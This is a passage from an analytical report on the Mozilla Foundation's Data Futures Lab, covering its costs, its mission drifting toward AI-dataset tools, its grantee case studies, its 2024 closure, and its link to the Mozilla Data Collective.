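The grants don't show the Lab's full cost, partly because the Lab meant to offer more than money. "We wanted the non-monetary component to be the biggest selling point," Morachimo told Siegel Family Endowment. Grantees received mentoring, training sessions, technical advice from Mozilla's experts and help with publicity. The Lab also held 19 community calls and three showcases. It had to choose grantees as well, and the 2024 round alone drew more than 250 applications from 54 countries for five awards. All of this took staff time, which the $1.5 million does not include.

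Mozilla Foundation's 2021 tax return does not give a separate budget for the Lab. It includes the Lab in a programme called "leadership development", together with fellowships and a scheme for teaching ethics to computer science students. The programme spent $11.1 million that year, including $4.4 million in grants. The Lab's five American grants made up about an eighth of the grant money. The other $6.7 million went on costs such as staff and operations, and the return does not show how much of that was for the Lab.

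Some of the Lab's expenses would be hard to separate even with full access to the accounts. Fellows advised grantees, but the Foundation recorded their fellowships under a separate heading. Researchers on the Insights team worked on the Lab's strategy and on other subjects. An executive such as Alotta supervised the Lab along with all of Global Programs.

According to the February 2021 slides, the Foundation budgeted $7.1 million for staff and consultants in Global Programs that year, or about $225,000 for each of the department's 31.5 posts. An ordinary employee probably cost less, because that average includes consultants. But as a rough estimate, if the Lab had employed two people for three years at that rate, they would have cost about $1.35 million, nearly as much as all the grants.

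## How did the Lab's stated mission change, and how did it end?

The Lab began by funding collective ways to govern data. Its last grants went mostly to open source tools for checking and improving the datasets used for AI. Mozilla then closed the Lab and does not appear to have explained why.

### From collective governance to AI datasets

Mozilla's description of the Lab's purpose changed almost every time. The descriptions appeared in announcements, yearly objectives and calls for proposals, including *Let’s Redesign Our Data Economy*, the Mozilla Foundation's call for the 2023 cohort.

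| Date | Document | Description or goal |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Launch announcement | "product and service prototypes using collective data governance models" |
| 2021 | Post on Fernando's appointment | "shift the power that big technology companies gain by harvesting data" back to communities |
| 2022 | Foundation objectives | "4 DFL Prototypes reach 20k users", and 60% more funding for projects led by underfunded communities |
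| Late 2022 | Call for the 2023 cohort | "mobilize communities to contribute their data for a shared benefit" |
| July 2023 | Call for the 2024 fund | "open source software needed to foster a more fair and just data ecosystem" |
| Undated | Lab website | "an experimental space for instigating new approaches to data stewardship challenges" |

The website's wording now appears at the top of even the Lab's older pages, so it doesn't show how Mozilla first described the Lab. The Mozilla Foundation used a close variant in March 2024, when it called the Lab "an experimental space for builders".

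Mozilla continued to object that private companies control too much data and keep most of the benefit, and it still offered builders money and contacts. The biggest change was that it stopped using collective governance as the test of what belonged in the Lab. Applicants to the 2023 cohort needed a working prototype and a public interest problem to solve. Mozilla Foundation was "especially interested" in projects where contributors made decisions about their data together, but did not require this, so a charity that collected donated data and decided alone how to use it could have qualified.

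The 2023 cohort reflects this change. Tidepool collects data from people's diabetes devices for research, and OONI coordinates tests of which websites are blocked around the world. DataKind was combining existing data to map poor broadband access in the US, and Tattle was developing a browser plugin against online abuse of women. Only Posmo, a cooperative whose members decide who gets their travel data, closely matches the 2020 description.

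The campaign for collective data rights also faded. In 2021 the Foundation wanted regulators in five jurisdictions to use its proposals. A year later it aimed to publish a policy position shared across Mozilla's organisations, which it could do without persuading any government. The call for the 2024 fund invited tools to help people exercise existing digital rights, such as those in the GDPR, rather than seeking new ones.

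The 2022 objectives added a target for reach of 20,000 users, which could mean 20,000 for each of the four prototypes or for all four together. Mozilla Foundation credits one member of that year's cohort, the Drivers Cooperative, with more than 5,000 drivers and 40,000 riders. If riders counted as users, and the cooperative already had that many when it joined, it alone met the combined target before the Lab began supporting it. The goal of 60% more funding for underfunded communities has no published baseline, and it covered other Mozilla grants as well as the Lab's.

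Generative AI explains only part of the change. The Lab had already loosened its focus on collective governance before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, as applications for the 2023 cohort had closed 19 days earlier. AI had been part of the Lab's rationale from the beginning, but the 2024 fund was the first to make AI datasets the main subject. "At the core of all AI are large datasets that aim to represent us," Mozilla Foundation wrote, and it asked for tools to deal with bias, privacy and consent in those datasets.

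Three of the five resulting grants paid for ways to inspect data or models:

- the Data Provenance Initiative traced the sources and licences of more than 2,000 datasets used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a language model to particular tasks;
- Imperial College London was building a toolkit to find privacy risks in synthetic data, which an AI system generates to stand in for real records;
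- Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina was compiling a dataset of local stereotypes, to help auditors find discrimination in language models.

The other two stayed closer to the Lab's origins. A law group at the University of Pretoria was writing a data licence for cases where Creative Commons terms leave communities open to exploitation, and the FLAIR Initiative was helping an Indigenous community build speech recognition from its own recordings.

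The contrast with 2020 arises partly from comparing two different funds, since the Infrastructure Fund was always meant for shared tools. But the Lab chose no prototype cohort after 2023, so in its final year it funded only shared tools.

### What the numbers support

Siegel Family Endowment's case study gives the fullest account of the Lab's results. It lists 383 projects submitted to open calls, 20 funded projects, 19 community calls, three showcases and 323 registered members of the community that joined those calls. Siegel funded the Lab, so it had reasons to be positive, as did the staff and grantees it interviewed.

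The 383 submissions support one of the Lab's founding assumptions, that builders lacked money for experiments. They are weaker evidence of demand for collective governance. The 2024 fund, which called for open source data tools, attracted more than 250 applications. If Siegel counted them in the same way, they made up roughly two thirds of the total, and all the earlier open calls together drew about 130 at most.

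The other figures mainly measure activity. Nineteen calls would cover little more than a year and a half of the "monthly" series Siegel describes. Siegel also reports that public events reached "thousands of people" and that many projects had thousands of users, but doesn't say how many of those users came because of the Lab's support.

### The Drivers Cooperative: income before data

The Drivers Cooperative is a driver-owned ride-hailing company in New York. Erik Forman, a union organiser who co-founded it, told Siegel Family Endowment that signing up drivers was easy compared with building and running the app with far too little money.

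Forman found that drivers were less concerned about owning their data than other projects in the Lab were. The data that ride-hailing companies held about them was not especially sensitive, and the companies had not tried to sell it. Drivers worried about low and unstable pay, and most did not at first see what this had to do with data. The pricing algorithm uses data about trips and drivers to set what each driver earns, and Forman credited the Lab with helping the cooperative explain this connection.

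The cooperative then changed the algorithm. In a pilot, its payment system guaranteed drivers at least $30 an hour before expenses such as fuel. The cooperative also set up an elected board to review customer disputes, so that software would not decide them alone, and trained some drivers as data analysts.

This supports Mozilla's argument that control over data affects who makes money. It gives much less support to the idea that people will join an organisation to gain that control, because the drivers had joined a business that offered them better pay, and owning the business also gave them power over the data. A data trust would have given them a trustee to bargain with Uber, but Uber would have kept the algorithm.

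By late 2024 the cooperative had more than 9,000 drivers in New York and was expanding to Colorado and Minnesota. It is unclear how much of this the Lab made possible, because the cooperative already had thousands of drivers and a working app. Forman said, "I would define the entire project we've done as a prototype." Siegel does not report how many drivers the pay guarantee covered or whether the cooperative could afford to keep it.

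### Te Hiku Media: a licence others could adapt

Te Hiku Media, a small non-profit radio station in the far north of New Zealand, had a more direct interest in controlling data. Its archive holds interviews and stories that Māori elders recorded in their own language. The station used 300 hours of recorded speech to build transcription software, partly with Mozilla's open source speech recognition tool, DeepSpeech. It refused to put the archive on YouTube or similar sites, where companies might use it to train models.

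Te Hiku built its own platform instead and wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence. Users must ask permission, and anything created from the data must belong to the Māori people and benefit them directly. "Data equals land," Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku told Siegel Family Endowment. "They've taken our land and now they're back for our data."

The Lab's 2022 grant paid to finish documenting the licence and platform so that other Indigenous communities could write their own licences. The grant also fitted that year's objectives, in which the Foundation hoped communities with "different systems of thought" would help redefine governance.

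This grant fits the plan to fund something once and let others copy it better than any of the Lab's other grants. A community can adapt a licence without building a company, though it still needs a way to notice and challenge misuse. Mahelona said that interest had grown and that people would not have heard Te Hiku's story without Mozilla. But Siegel names no community that had adopted or adapted the licence, so the evidence shows more attention but not wider use. Te Hiku had written the licence and built its tools for its own reasons, and the Lab helped spread an idea that already worked.

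### Judging the Lab by its effect on the field

The Lab did not expect every grantee to survive. Fernando told Siegel Family Endowment that if an organisation failed, "the outcome we want is to learn from the experiment they did". Staff therefore looked for long-term changes in the field, such as new relationships and new projects, and treated counts of events and grants as stand-ins for these changes.

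This is a sensible way to judge experiments, because a fund that backed only safe projects would learn little, and a failed cooperative might still leave behind a useful contract or a warning for the next one. The Lab also brought two grantees, the Drivers Cooperative and Driver's Seat, together with StopClub to discuss how StopClub could use their knowledge of driver data. StopClub was planning to expand into the United States.

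Almost any result can count as success. Siegel praises Posmo for offering a model that others can use "regardless of whether this particular grantee is successful". That may be true, but checking it would require finding others who have used the model. Siegel also mentions "inevitable failures" without naming one or explaining what anyone learned from it, although learning from failures was the reason for accepting them. The field might also have grown without the Lab, since privacy laws and generative AI were drawing attention to the same problems.

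No independent evaluation of the Lab appears to be public. The closest is an outside review of Mozilla's fellowships and awards. Superbloom's *Reflections on the Mozilla Fellowships and Awards Impact Evaluation* agrees that impact is hard to measure in a young field. It suggests mapping how relationships develop, but warns that a funder must build this in from the start. The Lab's published figures cover events and members, but not who began working with whom or what came of it.

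### The closure

Siegel reported in November 2024 that the Lab had "ceased as a standalone initiative", without giving a cause, and added that its success had inspired the wider Foundation to adopt its approach to funding and tailored support. The Foundation was still using cohorts in December 2025, when it was inviting projects to join one on democracy and AI (Mozilla, 2025), though the invitation did not credit the Lab.

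Layoffs at the Foundation probably played a part in the Lab's end. On 30 October 2024 Nabiha Syed, the executive director, told staff by email that the advocacy and global programs divisions were no longer part of the organisation, according to TechSpot, which put the Foundation's workforce at about 120. The cuts removed 30% of staff, according to Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff*. J. Bob Alotta led Global Programs when the Lab launched and was still responsible for the Lab's objective in 2022, so the Lab very likely belonged to one of the eliminated divisions. Mozilla's public statement, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024), refers only to "ending some of the work we have historically pursued" and does not mention the Lab.

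Several staff quotations in the case study have verbs in square brackets, as in "Our goal [was] to fund projects", which suggests that staff spoke in the present tense and an editor changed it later. The closing page still includes an invitation to the Lab's public events. Siegel seems to have conducted the interviews while the Lab was running and learned of the closure late, which would fit the October layoffs.

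Yet the Lab had been slowing down for months. Its last call for applications closed in August 2023, its last grants came in March 2024, and it held a showcase in Amsterdam that June. The layoffs may have ended a programme that the Foundation had already stopped renewing.

The Lab's web pages do not mention any of this. In 2026 they were still online, described its work in the present tense and included an appeal to funders for support. An online directory of civic technology still listed the Lab as active that July.

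### The Mozilla Data Collective

A year after the layoffs, the Foundation launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities and organisations share datasets with AI developers on terms they choose. They can publish data openly, limit it to research or a particular region, or charge for it. By May 2026, over 190 organisations had contributed more than 600 datasets, including oral histories from Cameroon and Romansh newspapers from Switzerland, according to Mozilla Foundation (2026).

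That month the Foundation announced that the Collective had become a separate British company, "mission-locked" to protect its social purpose. The Foundation had committed up to $10 million and already spent $5 million of it, more than three times what the Lab awarded in grants.

The Mozilla Data Collective's website says it has "dual roots" in Common Voice and the Data Futures Lab, and Diedrick repeated the phrase in the abstract for a March 2026 talk (*Mozilla Data Collective*). But Mozilla does not explain what the Lab contributed, and the evidence for Common Voice's role is much stronger. Mozilla Foundation's launch announcement, *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025), calls the platform an evolution of Common Voice and does not mention the Lab. An enlarged Common Voice team built the platform, and its founder and chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, used to run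 Common Voice.

The need for it also came from Common Voice. *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (Gillin, 2026) reports that as generative AI spread, communities that had donated speech began to ask who benefited when large AI companies used open datasets. Some still wanted their data to be open to all, while others wanted payment or more control.

The Lab's influence is clearest in the choice of governance. Mozilla Data Collective tells data owners they can govern a dataset as an individual, a cooperative, a trust "or something else". A community can therefore bring its own collective governance, whereas the Lab set out to fund the work of creating it. The company is not a cooperative. Mozilla lists three directors: Lewis-Jong, Syed and Amy Keating, the chief operating officer for Mozilla's group of organisations.

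Payment is a bigger departure, because Mozilla had insisted in 2020 that its research was not about selling personal data. The Collective's sellers are mostly organisations with datasets to license. They keep the whole fee, and the buyer pays the platform an extra 5%. Mozilla advertised these terms at launch, but in May 2026 it was still promising to introduce payments "soon".

The Collective also faces the difficulty Te Hiku had with its licence. The Foundation's launch announcement listed watermarking, custom licences and legal remedies among the safeguards against misuse. On the same day, in Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025), Lewis-Jong acknowledged that mechanisms to enforce such custom terms did not yet exist, "but that is exactly what we're trying to build". The platform has since added a way for owners to approve each developer before a download. This lets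 a community turn away a company it distrusts but can't stop an approved developer from breaking the terms.
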